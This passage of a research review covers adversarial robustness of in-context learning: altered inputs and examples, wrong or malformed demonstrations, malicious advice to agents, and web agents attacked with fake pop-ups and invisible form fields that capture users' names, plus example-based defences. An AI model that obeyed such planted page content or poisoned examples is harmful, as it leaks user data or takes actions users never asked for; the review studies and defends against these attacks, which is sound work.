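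Using more examples did not reliably help either. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of random examples from 2 to 16 per label, accuracy under attack stayed between 44% and 46% on one set of film reviews, fell from 14.0% to 7.3% on RTE, and rose from 24.1% to 39.9% on TREC. TREC has six labels, and accuracy on its unaltered text rose by nearly as much, which suggests that the extra examples mostly taught the model the task.

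### When the adversary can alter the examples

Retrieval helped against altered inputs but made the model more vulnerable to altered examples. When Yu and colleagues changed only the wording of the examples, the attack cut accuracy by 24.1% with random examples and by 27.7% to 31.5% with retrieved ones. Retrieved examples are more relevant, which could make the model rely on them too heavily.

The harm from retrieval is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. When the adversary swapped the examples' labels, the loss was about 90% with either retrieved or random examples. When the swaps had to preserve the overall proportion of each label, retrieval was safer, with losses of 53.0% to 56.4% against 59.8% for random examples. Averaged over all three attacks on the examples, retrieval was between half a point better and 1.5 points worse than random examples, depending on the retriever.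 The evidence that retrieval increases exposure comes mainly from the reworded examples.

Longer prompts also give an adversary more text to alter. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that more examples can make such attacks more effective. When Yu and colleagues used Instructor to retrieve examples for classifying film reviews, increasing the number from 2 to 16 per label lowered accuracy with reworded examples from 71.3% to 62.1%, although accuracy without an attack barely changed.

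How much this trade-off matters depends on who can write to the store. A firm takes on little of the added risk if it checks its examples by hand and then locks them, but if it automatically saves customers' messages as future examples, an adversary can influence both the input and the examples. Filtering the store helps only partly. In *MemMorph* (2026), which planted misleading records in the memories of tool-using agents, the best of three filters cut the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half the tasks.

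### DARD: adding altered inputs to the store

Yu and colleagues also built a defence called DARD, short for Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences. It turns the store into a source of matched examples, as follows:

1. Retrieve the training examples most similar to the test inputs, and remove duplicates.
2. Run the three attack programs on these examples, and keep only the altered versions that mislead the model.
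3. Pair each altered version with its original, correct label and add it to the store.
4. For each new input, retrieve examples from the enlarged store, allowing at most one version of any example into the prompt. Without this limit, most of the retrieved examples were variants of each other, and both clean accuracy and robustness suffered.

The test used RTE, which has two labels. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three attacks. It also includes an adversarially trained model, which was fine-tuned on altered inputs with their correct labels.

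| Method | Clean accuracy, without → with defence | Accuracy under attack, without → with defence | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARD, BM25 | 71.5 → 74.4 | 18.5 → 27.5 | 0.17 |
| DARD, SBERT | 72.2 → 74.2 | 8.5 → 30.7 | 0.35 |
| DARD, Instructor | 73.3 → 71.4 | 12.8 → 20.2 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial training, random examples | 73.0 → 77.2 | 10.7 → 30.5 | 0.32 |

The paper's headline figure is a 15-point reduction in attack success rate, from 74.1% to 58.5%, but this compares BM25 without the defence to SBERT with it. When the retriever was the same in both conditions, the reduction was about 11 points for BM25 and Instructor and 30 for SBERT, which had the highest attack success rate without the defence.

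DARD's improvements are mostly specific to the attacks, since clean accuracy changed by three points at most. But the model is still not fit for use against these attacks, because even the best result, 30.7%, is well below chance. A program that always answered "true" would be right about half the time, and no edit to the text could lower its score.

DARD with SBERT matched adversarial training under attack, as the difference of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful with 277 test cases. DARD saves less computation than the label "training-free" implies, because both defences need the altered examples, and finding each one takes many calls to the model. Yu and colleagues give no total computing time for either defence, but one attack on one test set usually took between 1 and 2.5 hours on one or two data-centre graphics processors. DARD avoids fine-tuning and the memory it requires, and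 a developer can add new examples without retraining, but every query needs a search of the store and a prompt full of examples.

Two features of the test probably make DARD look more effective than it is. First, the researchers chose which examples to alter by looking up the neighbours of the test inputs, so the store was tailored to the test. (Their figures for its size are inconsistent. They report altered versions of 7,293 distinct examples, but list only 2,489 training examples for RTE.) Second, the attacks ran at fixed settings, and a more persistent adversary might succeed more often. In tests of models that score texts, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that a defence seemed to reduce attack success much more when the attacker's search budget was small than when it was large.

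### Codex and the choice of a fixed set of examples

*On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (Zhuo, Li and colleagues, 2023), published a year earlier, reports tests of simpler remedies on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Codex had to turn questions, such as one about the population of Missouri, into database queries, which counted as correct if they returned the right result. This is closer to acting than classification is, because a machine runs the output. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways, including typos, deleted words, paraphrases and distracting phrases, and human experts picked the versions that best kept the meaning. Within each test, every question came with the same examples.

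The table gives accuracy on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, as the number of clean examples grew.

| Examples | Original questions | Altered questions, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1 | 41.4 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 84.6 | 66.6 | 18.0 |

Fifty examples raised accuracy on altered questions by 25 points, a recovery share of 1.6. They raised accuracy on the original questions by 27 points, so none of the gain was specific to the alterations. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that more examples improve robustness, which is true on their own measure. Among questions that Codex handled correctly in their original form, the share it still handled correctly after alteration rose from 75.7% with five examples to 83.2% with fifty. Both results give a developer reason to add examples, but the benefit seems to come from learning the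 database and the task.

Adding altered copies of the examples already in the prompt helped little, about as much as adding new clean examples or slightly less. The researchers took ten clean examples and added altered versions of them, using one kind of alteration at a time. The share of correct answers that survived alteration was 77.3% with the clean examples alone, between 77.3% and 78.5% with the altered versions added, and 78.7% with ten new clean examples added instead. On Scholar, a harder set of questions about academic papers, only paraphrased examples beat additional clean ones, and only by 0.6 points.

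The choice of clean examples seemed to matter more. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the available questions into clusters by their vocabulary and took one from each, which gave a more varied set than random selection. With 50 examples, this raised accuracy on altered GeoQuery questions from 66.6% to 77.7%. Accuracy on the originals rose by about the same amount, from 74.2% to 85.6%, so variety helped with both kinds of question. Some of the gain may be luck, because another random selection of 50 examples had scored 84.6% on the originals.

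Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and no one appears to have repeated either comparison on a current language model. The weaknesses they exploited remain. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that write database queries, reports that paraphrasing the question still lowers the score of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model by about 10 points. Without examples, Codex lost 25 points to paraphrasing, but on different questions, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The results of Mu and colleagues showed that simple misspellings are a smaller problem for GPT-4o and later models, so there is less for examples to recover.

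### Alterations missing from the store

The same three programs were used to fill DARD's store and to test it. A real adversary can use another method, so the value of such a store depends on whether its examples help against alterations it doesn't contain. The Codex experiment weakly suggests that they may not. Adding examples with one kind of alteration to the prompt barely changed the average score across all seven kinds, six of which were absent from the prompt. But the average doesn't show whether the examples helped against their own kind of alteration.

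Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this more directly, although not on language models. The models they used, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, classify a row of a table after reading up to 10,000 labelled rows as context, much as a language model reads examples. The researchers replaced clean context rows with altered ones that kept their correct labels. They altered the rows with either a weak attack or a strong one, which runs the weak attack and then searches further. The table gives accuracy on the class the adversary wanted to disguise, always under the strong attack.

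| Data and model | Clean context | Context altered by weak attack | Context altered by strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links, TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 25.9 | 69.4 |
| Phishing links, TabICL | 20.2 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| Credit requests, TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| Credit requests, TabICL | 10.2 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| Intensive-care patients, TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
| Intensive-care patients, TabICL | 30.5 | 50.3 | 54.7 |

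Examples of the weak attack always helped against the strong one, but the gain ranged from 2% to 82% of that achieved with examples of the strong attack. On the phishing data, a context containing examples of the weak attack raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under that attack from 47.6% to 94.7%, but the same context barely helped against the strong attack. A developer who tested only against the attack shown in the context could therefore badly overestimate how well the defence works against others.

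Altering the context also gave higher accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning in all six cases when both used the strong attack, which supports the idea behind DARD. In these cases, however, it took about as much computing time.

A remedy that doesn't depend on examples of the attack would avoid the coverage problem but may be weaker. Mu and colleagues tried a dictionary-based spelling corrector on maths questions with wrong or shuffled letters. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 87.0% to 92.1% on one set and lowered it from 89.2% to 86.4% on another. Their method, built from examples of the same kind of error, reached about 95% on both.

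Another possibility is to build caution into the model's weights and let clean examples supply only the task. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that this can work in a simplified setting. Each input is a list of numbers belonging to one of two classes, and an adversary may shift it by a limited distance. A classifier gives each number a weight and adds up the results. If μ holds the average values for one class (the other class has their negatives) and Σ describes their spread, the best weights are

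w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the distance the adversary can shift the input.

Suppose one feature averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another, independent of it, averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two are equally reliable on clean inputs, where the best weights are 1 and 5. But an adversary who can shift the input by 0.38 can easily reverse the second feature. Against this adversary, τ is about 0.5 and the best weights become 0.67 and 0.37. Clean examples can show which features indicate the class, but not how far an adversary will shift the input.

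Kumano shows that a simplified transformer can learn to resist attacks if it trains on attacked inputs from many tasks. When it is then given N clean examples of a new task, its error under attack exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A model with standard training cannot reach that minimum even with unlimited examples. However, the model trained on attacked inputs can be less accurate on clean inputs, and it needs more examples than the standard model to get equally close to its best possible error.

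## Prompts in which the examples are wrong

Experimenters sometimes deliberately put examples with a faulty answer, action or format in a prompt, leaving the test input intact, to learn what a model takes from its examples. If scrambling one part of every example hardly changes the score, the model wasn't relying on that part. These experiments also show the risk of using unchecked examples.

### Labels, inputs and instructions

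Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, ran such tests on ten models that are now old, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their full prompt had a task instruction, four examples and the test item. Each example had an input, a short question such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?", and a label. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama-2-70B on eight classification tasks.

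| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything intact | 72.3 |
| Random words in place of the labels | 1.1 |
| Unrelated sentences in place of the example inputs | 57.6 |
| Random words in place of the instruction and short questions | 52.1 |
| No instruction or short questions, intact examples | 53.8 |

The score of 1.1 with random labels has more to do with the scoring than with the model's grasp of the task. An answer counted only if it matched the original label, so a model that saw four examples ending in random words and answered with another random word got nothing, however well it understood the question. Five of the eight tasks have only two labels, so guessing among the permitted labels would have scored about 50% on those. The result does show how strongly examples set the form of the answer, because the instruction at the top of the prompt still listed the permitted labels and the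 model followed the examples instead.

The model scored 57.6 when the example inputs were unrelated sentences, keeping about four fifths of its accuracy even though the examples no longer showed which kind of text goes with which label. The loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 86% to 35% on sorting news articles by topic, which accounts for over two fifths of the average drop. It fell only from 81% to 77% on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 test items.

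Wrong labels drawn from the permitted set did much less harm than random words. Most models lost between 0 and 6 points, in line with the 2022 finding that random labels hardly matter, but Llama-2-70B lost 18.6. Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that bigger models are more sensitive to what a prompt means. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the chat version of the same model apparently lost 6 points or less.

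Consistent errors in the examples do more harm than random ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), eight correct examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight classification tasks from 69.5% with no examples to 79.3%. When every label was reversed, accuracy fell, and it kept falling as the number of examples grew. The harm from faulty reasoning can also grow with the number of examples, even if the final answers are right. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that corrupted reasoning steps increasingly reduced accuracy on date questions and grade-school maths, halving it at 40 examples, but barely affected other tasks.

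Misleading examples can also influence a model more than misleading statements do. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested Qwen3 base models on prompts that contained both. Removing the examples raised the share of factually correct answers by 29.8 percentage points on average, while removing only the statement raised it by 7.5. Larger models were better at learning from examples but worse at resisting misleading ones. As models improve at in-context learning, good examples may therefore help more and bad ones may do more harm.

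### How one model combines its examples

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used corrupted prompts in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* to trace how examples influence the answer inside Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. Such a model builds a numerical representation at every position in the text, layer by layer, and each position can draw on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. The researchers wanted to know which of these links the model needs.

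They used five simple tasks, such as giving the capital of a country or the past tense of a verb, and tested links as follows:

1. Take a normal prompt, with three or ten examples and a query.
2. Make a corrupted copy in which random words replace every input and output, including the query, while the punctuation and the number of tokens stay the same.
3. Run the model on the normal prompt, but whenever position B draws on position A, supply what A would have contributed in the corrupted copy.
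4. Check the answer. If accuracy holds up, the link from A to B was carrying nothing that the task required.

The researchers also cut all links except a chosen few to test whether those few were enough. In the simplest arrangement, which they tested first, each example's output draws only on its own input, and the position just before the answer then draws on the query and all the outputs. This kept at least 85% of the model's normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the tasks of naming capital cities and capitalising words.

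The missing part was the flow of information from earlier examples to later ones. Restoring it brought accuracy with ten examples to at least 90% of normal on all five tasks. The model therefore seems to use earlier examples to interpret later ones in its lower layers, then combine the examples in its middle and upper layers, at the position where the answer begins. The information passed between examples was mostly about the types of input and output, for instance that the inputs are countries and the outputs are cities. Without it, the model often copied a word from the prompt.

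An experiment with mismatched examples helps explain why models sometimes tolerate wrong labels. The researchers supplied the answer position with information from examples that had the right kinds of words in the wrong pairs, such as France with London. Accuracy collapsed on four of the five tasks but stayed above 90% of normal on the fifth, naming the sport an athlete plays. The model already knew who plays what, so it only needed the examples to indicate that the answer is a sport.

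The delivery agent probably makes both kinds of decision. A wrong example may do little damage where common sense determines the action, such as when a customer asks for delivery tomorrow. It is likely to do more damage where the action depends on one of the firm's own rules, such as the rule about second failed attempts.

Bakalova and colleagues also tested examples that were correct but uninformative. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and the past, so an example that pairs "put" with "put" could belong to a copying task. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model still gave the right past tense 95% of the time. The simplest arrangement, without communication between examples, was right 56% of the time, compared with 93% on ordinary prompts for this task.

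The three clear examples made the difference. When the researchers replaced the information these examples contributed with information from a prompt in which every example was clear, accuracy dropped sharply, even though the replacements were good examples of the task. So the information from a clear example has to reflect the ambiguous examples around it before it can override them. This is encouraging for anyone whose examples are merely vague. However, there was a rule that fitted all ten examples, which is not the case when a prompt contains a wrong one.

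### One wrong example among several right ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested that harder case with two tasks. In one, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14". In the other, the model learns what colour an invented word stands for. Models did no better than chance on either task without examples, but were 82% to 99% accurate when given four correct ones.

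The researchers then made one example follow a different rule. In a prompt about addition, for instance, three examples showed addition and one showed subtraction (7 ? 2 = 5). This lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across four Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and by as much as 58 points. Accuracy still fell with eight examples, seven of which followed the right rule.

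A model that took a majority vote would lose no accuracy when only a minority of the examples are wrong. It would find the rule behind each example, and if three used addition and one used subtraction, it would add the numbers in the query. It would give the same answer if the split were seven to one.

Nor can a reasonable amount of doubt explain the loss. Suppose each example has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one is equally likely to follow either of the other two operations. If plus and minus were equally likely at the start, three examples of plus and one of minus favour plus by

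(0.9 / 0.05)² = 324 to 1.

With seven against one, the exponent becomes 6 and the odds are about 34 million to 1. A model that weighed the evidence this way would almost never choose minus.

The models' errors also show that the corrupted example influenced their answers. On the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Picking at random between the two wrong operations would have produced that answer about half the time. Writing out their reasoning before answering did not eliminate the problem for the Qwen3 models.

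The harm also depended on the wrong example's position in the prompt, unlike in a vote, where the order of the ballots doesn't matter. Jiao and colleagues traced this partly to attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. Some heads in the early and middle layers attended disproportionately to certain positions and responded strongly when the example there was wrong. Others, in the late layers, supported the right rule less when the prompt contained a wrong example.

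Measurements inside the models suggest that both rules persist until late in the computation. In one late layer, the right rule had a probability of 0.53 and the wrong one had zero when all the examples were correct. After one example was changed, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22, a much narrower lead than three to one. Disabling a few of the suspect heads improved accuracy under corruption by up to 11% in relative terms, but by only about 2% for Qwen3-4B, so the result is more useful as evidence that these heads contribute to the errors than as a way to fix them.

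All four models are small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. The prompt also never warned that an example might be wrong. A person who trusted every example might hesitate too, since no single operation fits them all. A developer could easily add such a warning, but the experiment didn't test whether it would help.

### Malformed examples and tool use

An example given to a decision-maker can show a sound choice in the wrong form. Kumar (2026), in *Meta-Tool*, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on four benchmarks. Gorilla requires a line of code that calls a particular programming interface, Spider 2.0 a database query, WebArena actions on a website, and InterCode a command typed into a Linux computer. Every prompt included the tool's documentation.

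The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed, first with five sound examples and then with one or two of them replaced by malformed ones. The malformed examples had faults such as broken syntax or parameters in the wrong order.

| Benchmark | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 sound, 1 malformed | 3 sound, 2 malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 2 | 24 | 36 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 26 | 14 |
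| Spider 2.0 | 26 | 46 | 44 | 58 | 58 | 64 | 60 | 56 |
| WebArena | 30 | 24 | 32 | 34 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| InterCode | 50 | 46 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 54 | 52 | 52 |
| Average | 27.0 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 37.0 |

Sound examples helped a lot on Gorilla and Spider but very little on the other two benchmarks. Most of the average gain came from the first two examples. Each benchmark had only 50 tasks, so the standard error of a single score is around 7 points, and most of the small differences in the table are noise. The fall on Spider from 64% to 56% could be chance, but the fall on Gorilla from 38% to 14% is probably too large for that.

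Performance most likely fell so much on Gorilla because its scoring requires exact names and correctly formatted parameters, so a slightly malformed call fails even if the model chose the right function. All 31 of the model's failures with five correct examples were formatting errors. Spider allows more variation, because many differently written database queries return the same rows. All 18 failures on Spider were valid queries that retrieved the wrong data.

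Strictness alone doesn't explain the pattern. Most failures on InterCode were also format errors, yet malformed examples lowered the score there by only two points. The model could already complete half of those tasks with documentation and no examples, so it had little need for them. On Gorilla, it completed 2% without examples. A bad example seems to do most harm where the model depends on its examples for the format and the software accepts no deviation from it.

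Kumar compares the malformed sets with five sound examples, which mixes two effects because each malformed example also replaced a sound one. Comparing them with smaller sets of sound examples separates the two. On Gorilla, three sound examples gave 32%, while three sound and two malformed ones gave 14%. On Spider, the same comparison gives 58% and 56%. The malformed examples therefore did harm of their own on Gorilla, while on Spider the loss came mainly from having fewer sound examples. The sets may have differed in other ways, such as order, but the results suggest fairly clearly that, for a strict format, leaving out a doubtful example is better than keeping it to make up the number.

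The prompt template for Gorilla documents the permitted formats and includes an instruction to use them exactly as shown, but success still fell when the examples broke them. Something similar happened to Llama-2-70B when random words replaced the labels. With no examples, documentation alone raised the average from 3.5% to about 26%, so writing the correct format into the instructions is worthwhile, but the examples still need to be checked.

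Even correct examples can conflict. *PortAgent* (2025) describes a system that writes code for dispatching vehicles in a port terminal. The system did better with one example than with none or three, although each of the three solved one of the test scenarios. The paper's explanation is that slightly different solutions introduced conflicting patterns. That is plausible, but the single example solved a classic version of the problem, so it may have been a better guide.

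### Bad advice and an agent's own mistakes

An agent that works in steps also receives guidance that no developer put in the prompt. In *Under the Influence* (2026), an adviser gives recent language-model agents either helpful or malicious advice as they work on a task. Without advice, the models' average success rate was between 67% and 74%. Helpful advice raised the average by about 20 points to 91%, with gains ranging from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28 for Qwen3.8-27B. Malicious advice misled current frontier models often enough that the paper concludes they lack vigilance.

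The paper also reports that skill at the task did not predict resistance to malicious advice. The correlation was 0.28, but with only 18 data points, the true relation could be anything from slightly negative to fairly strongly positive. The safer conclusion is that a capable agent may still be easy to mislead. Advice recommends an action rather than demonstrating one, as an example does, but an agent that follows bad advice from an unknown adviser seems unlikely to be much more resistant to a bad example from its own developer.

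An agent's record of its own failed actions may work like a set of wrong examples. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Cost of Failure*, using Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent completed 40.1% of tasks when its record contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failures and error messages filled at least 40% of the record. Hard tasks also cause more failures, so this comparison is weak evidence that the failures in the record lowered the completion rate.

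The researchers paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions into the record. This changed neither the simulated world nor the number of moves the agent had left. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of equal length. Three failures lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 points and three neutral entries by 5.6 to 5.9, so most of that loss came from the extra length. Across all settings, failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

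Deleting one failed action from a record raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The two ranges come from different sets of runs, and deletion also shortens the record, so they don't show that the second deletion helps much more than the first. Wang and colleagues don't settle why deletion helps. The agent may be imitating the record, since a record full of rejected commands makes another rejected command a likely continuation. But the error messages can also be useful, because the agent can learn from them what not to try again.

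### Choosing and checking examples for a defence

Developers can automatically catch errors of form in the examples by passing each example's action through the software that will execute the real actions. For the delivery agent, this check would catch an example that ends in "Retry tomorrow" when the software accepts only RETRY. The check takes little effort, and on strict interfaces it probably prevents the most damage.

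A person needs to check the examples for errors of judgement, because RETRY is a valid command even when the right action was to return the parcel. Adding correct examples to outnumber a wrong one is not a reliable remedy, since one wrong example in eight still did harm. A developer can look for wrong examples by removing each example in turn and measuring success on a set of test cases. If the score rises, the removed example should be checked again. Testing the examples in different orders also helps, because the harm a wrong example does can depend heavily on its position. With only a few dozen test cases, these checks will find only the most harmful examples.

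Damaging an example to match corrupted inputs can make its label wrong, a risk that clean examples don't carry. Suppose the developer imitates a bad phone link by cutting a report off after "Gate locked", but keeps the label RETRY, which was correct for the full report. The right action is now to ask the driver, so the matched example teaches the agent to guess. A program that damages inputs and keeps their original labels will produce examples like this whenever it removes the words that decided the action. The developer therefore needs to check that a reader could still choose the action in each matched example from the damaged text alone.

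Examples can also become wrong after they have passed every check. If the firm decides to allow three delivery attempts instead of two, an old example that returns a parcel after the second attempt is now wrong, even though it looks tidy and uses a valid command. Stores from which a system retrieves examples automatically can also become outdated, as can records of past rewards. An adversary may also have altered the stored examples, and someone may have falsified the reward records. A date and a source on each example would at least let the firm find those affected by a policy change.

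A faulty example might do more harm when the input is also corrupted. An agent that can't understand much of a garbled report has less information to weigh against the examples, and may follow them more closely. None of these experiments damaged both the examples and the test input. To find out, a developer would have to test the same faulty example with both clean and garbled reports.

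## Web agents facing fake pop-ups and planted form fields

The most direct test of examples as a defence for decision-makers used agents that browse websites. In *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, Yang, Ci and Shou (2025) put worked examples of deceptive pages into the agents' prompts and counted how often the agents still fell for the deception. They scored actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. For two of the three attacks, they also tested clean pages, so those results cover both deceptive and clean pages, with and without the examples.

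### The attacks

At each step, a web agent reads a screenshot of the page and usually a text description of it. Anyone who can place content on the page, for instance by buying an advertisement or compromising the website, can corrupt what the agent reads without changing the user's request. Yang and colleagues took three such attacks from earlier work and ran most of their tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

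The fake pop-ups come from *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024). The pop-up shows a short version of the user's request and an instruction to click on the window. In the original tests on shopping and similar websites, GPT-4o clicked on the pop-up in 62.1% of the steps in which one appeared. The rate fell to 8.0% when the attacker had to guess the request from the page, and to 1.1% when the pop-up showed a false virus warning instead. The attack therefore reaches full strength only when the attacker already knows what the user asked for.

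The planted fields come from *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024). The attacker adds a form field to the page's code that is invisible on the screen and labelled as the right place for, say, the user's name. An agent that types the name there gives it to the attacker. The field then disappears and the agent can carry on, so the user may never notice. Yang and colleagues used three versions of this attack. In two, the attacker adds a new form with the misleading instruction either in its text or in a hidden label. In the third, the attacker copies the real field.

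The remaining attack is only a pop-up advertisement unrelated to the task. The agent fails if it responds to the advertisement instead of doing what the user wanted.

### Defensive and benign examples

Let a* be the right action on a corrupted page x̃, and a′ the action the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues look for a set of examples D that does two things:

raise P(a* | x̃, D) and lower P(a′ | x̃, D).

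An agent that does nothing achieves only the second aim. The researchers wrote the examples by hand and did not search for the best set.

A defensive example pairs a page containing a deceptive element with a correct response to it. A benign example shows a clean page and is meant to keep the agent from seeing threats where there are none. Both kinds go into the agent's conversation history, as if the agent had already handled those pages.

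Every response follows the same order:

1. A risk analysis, which names any suspicious or distracting elements and says to ignore them. In a benign example it reads "Nothing atypical identified".
2. A plan for the next step, if the agent normally writes one.
3. The action.

The main test used nine defensive examples, three for each attack. The agent that faced pop-ups also had three benign examples, and the form-filling agent had one. The agent that faced advertisements had none, because its dataset contains no clean pages. No experiment removed only the benign examples, so it is unclear how much they contribute.

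### Examples against written instructions

The table gives attack success rates in percent. For pop-ups, the rate is the share of steps in which the agent clicked one. For the other attacks, each trial is a single step.

| Attack | No defence | Instruction to ignore such content | Risk analysis, no defensive examples | Risk analysis, defensive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pop-ups | 58.3 | 53.8 | 55.3 | 5.1 |
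| Planted field, instruction in text | 41.5 | 43.3 | 48.5 | 11.7 |
| Planted field, instruction in hidden label | 42.7 | 45.6 | 53.8 | 17.0 |
| Planted copy of the real field | 42.7 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 3.5 |
| Advertisements, three versions | 17.4 to 26.6 | 6.4 to 14.6 | 0 | 0 |

Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues had found the same on their version of the test, where such an instruction moved GPT-4o from 62.1% to 60.3%. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) also reports that a written warning had almost no effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo when documents contained hidden instructions. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups probably helps so little because the agent has to recognise a pop-up before it can ignore it. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, the prompt told the agent in capital letters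 to ignore all pop-ups, but the agent mistook the pop-up for a legitimate link and clicked it.

The fourth column gives the results for a prompt that asked for a risk analysis but contained no defensive examples. The request alone stopped every advertisement, so the examples were unnecessary there. It did almost nothing against pop-ups, and with planted fields the attack succeeded somewhat more often than with no defence.

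For pop-ups, that column in effect compares clean examples with matched ones. The prompt still held the three benign examples, because the agent relies on examples for its output format. The model had seen the format and the risk analysis, but it still clicked on pop-ups in 55.3% of steps. Only examples that contained a deceptive element lowered the rate. The advantage of matched examples is far larger here than on misspelt or reworded questions. Pop-ups resemble the irrelevant sentences in maths problems in this respect, since one rule (the agent shouldn't take orders from a window on the page) covers all of them.

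This comparison is flawed because every benign example contains the verdict that nothing is atypical, and a model that sees the same verdict three times may repeat it when a pop-up appears. Clean examples without a fixed verdict might have done better than 55.3%. The flaw doesn't affect the comparison with the undefended agent, which clicked in 58.3% of steps.

### Number, similarity and order of the examples

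Yang and colleagues varied the number of defensive examples on the pop-up tasks, always keeping the three benign ones. Attack success was 55.3% with no defensive examples (as the table shows), 2.2% with one, 4.7% with two and 0.3% with three. One example was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the reduction. They attribute the uneven order of the last three figures to randomness between runs, so there is little reason to think that two examples are worse than one, or that three are much better.

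The main test, with nine defensive examples, gave 5.1%. Six of the nine showed other attacks and evidently added no protection against pop-ups. They may have made the three pop-up examples less effective, although the difference could again be variation between runs. A small number of examples was also enough in a related problem. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) retrieves examples to protect chat models from users trying to get around their safety rules, and four examples brought average attack success below 10%.

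The examples in these tests looked much like the pop-ups the agent would meet. When Yang and colleagues used three examples with a different visual style or a different kind of lure, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% with the similar examples. That is still a large improvement on 58.3%, and it suggests that the model learned more than the look of one window. But the dissimilar examples still showed pop-ups, and the experiment did not test whether they would protect the agent from a planted form field. In the tests on tables of data, a similar mismatch between the examples and the attack made examples of a weak attack unreliable against a strong one.

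Attack success was higher when the examples put the plan before the risk analysis (5.7% against 0.3%). What the model has already written influences what it writes next, so if the analysis comes first, the list of things to ignore is already in the text when the model picks an action. In one failure with the plan first, the agent planned to click on the pop-up, then described it as atypical, and then justified the click because it fitted the task. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the order, since even the worse order removed about nine tenths of the successful attacks. The agent also completed slightly more tasks with the plan first (49.2% against 44.4%), though the gap is only a few tasks.

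The defence worked about equally well on two other models of the time. With the full set of examples, attack success fell from 61.6% to 5.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 61.4% to 7.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A click rate of 5% per step could still be dangerous, because one click may be enough to do damage. An agent with an independent 5.1% chance of clicking at each of ten steps would click at least once in about 41% of tasks. The true figure may be lower, because clicks probably cluster in certain tasks and many tasks end sooner. But when Zhang and colleagues measured both rates in a test of a different defence, the agent clicked in 10.4% of steps and at least once in 44% of tasks. With a 0.3% chance per step, again assuming independence, an agent would click in about 3% of ten-step tasks, so the difference between the better and worse sets of examples could matter a good deal in practice.

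### Whether the agents did their tasks again

Yang and colleagues also conclude that the defence restored task success to near its original level in most scenarios. The table shows their success rates for GPT-4o in the four cells. It omits advertisements because there were no clean pages for comparison.

| Attack | Clean, without → with examples | Attacked, without → with examples | Recovery share | Points specific to the attack |
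|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pop-ups | 40.3 → 45.8 | 41.7 → 40.3 | none lost | −6.9 |
| Planted field, instruction in text | 87.7 → 84.8 | 48.0 → 73.7 | 0.65 | 28.6 |
| Planted field, instruction in hidden label | 87.7 → 84.8 | 47.4 → 66.7 | 0.48 | 22.2 |
| Planted copy of the real field | 87.7 → 84.8 | 46.2 → 81.9 | 0.86 | 38.6 |

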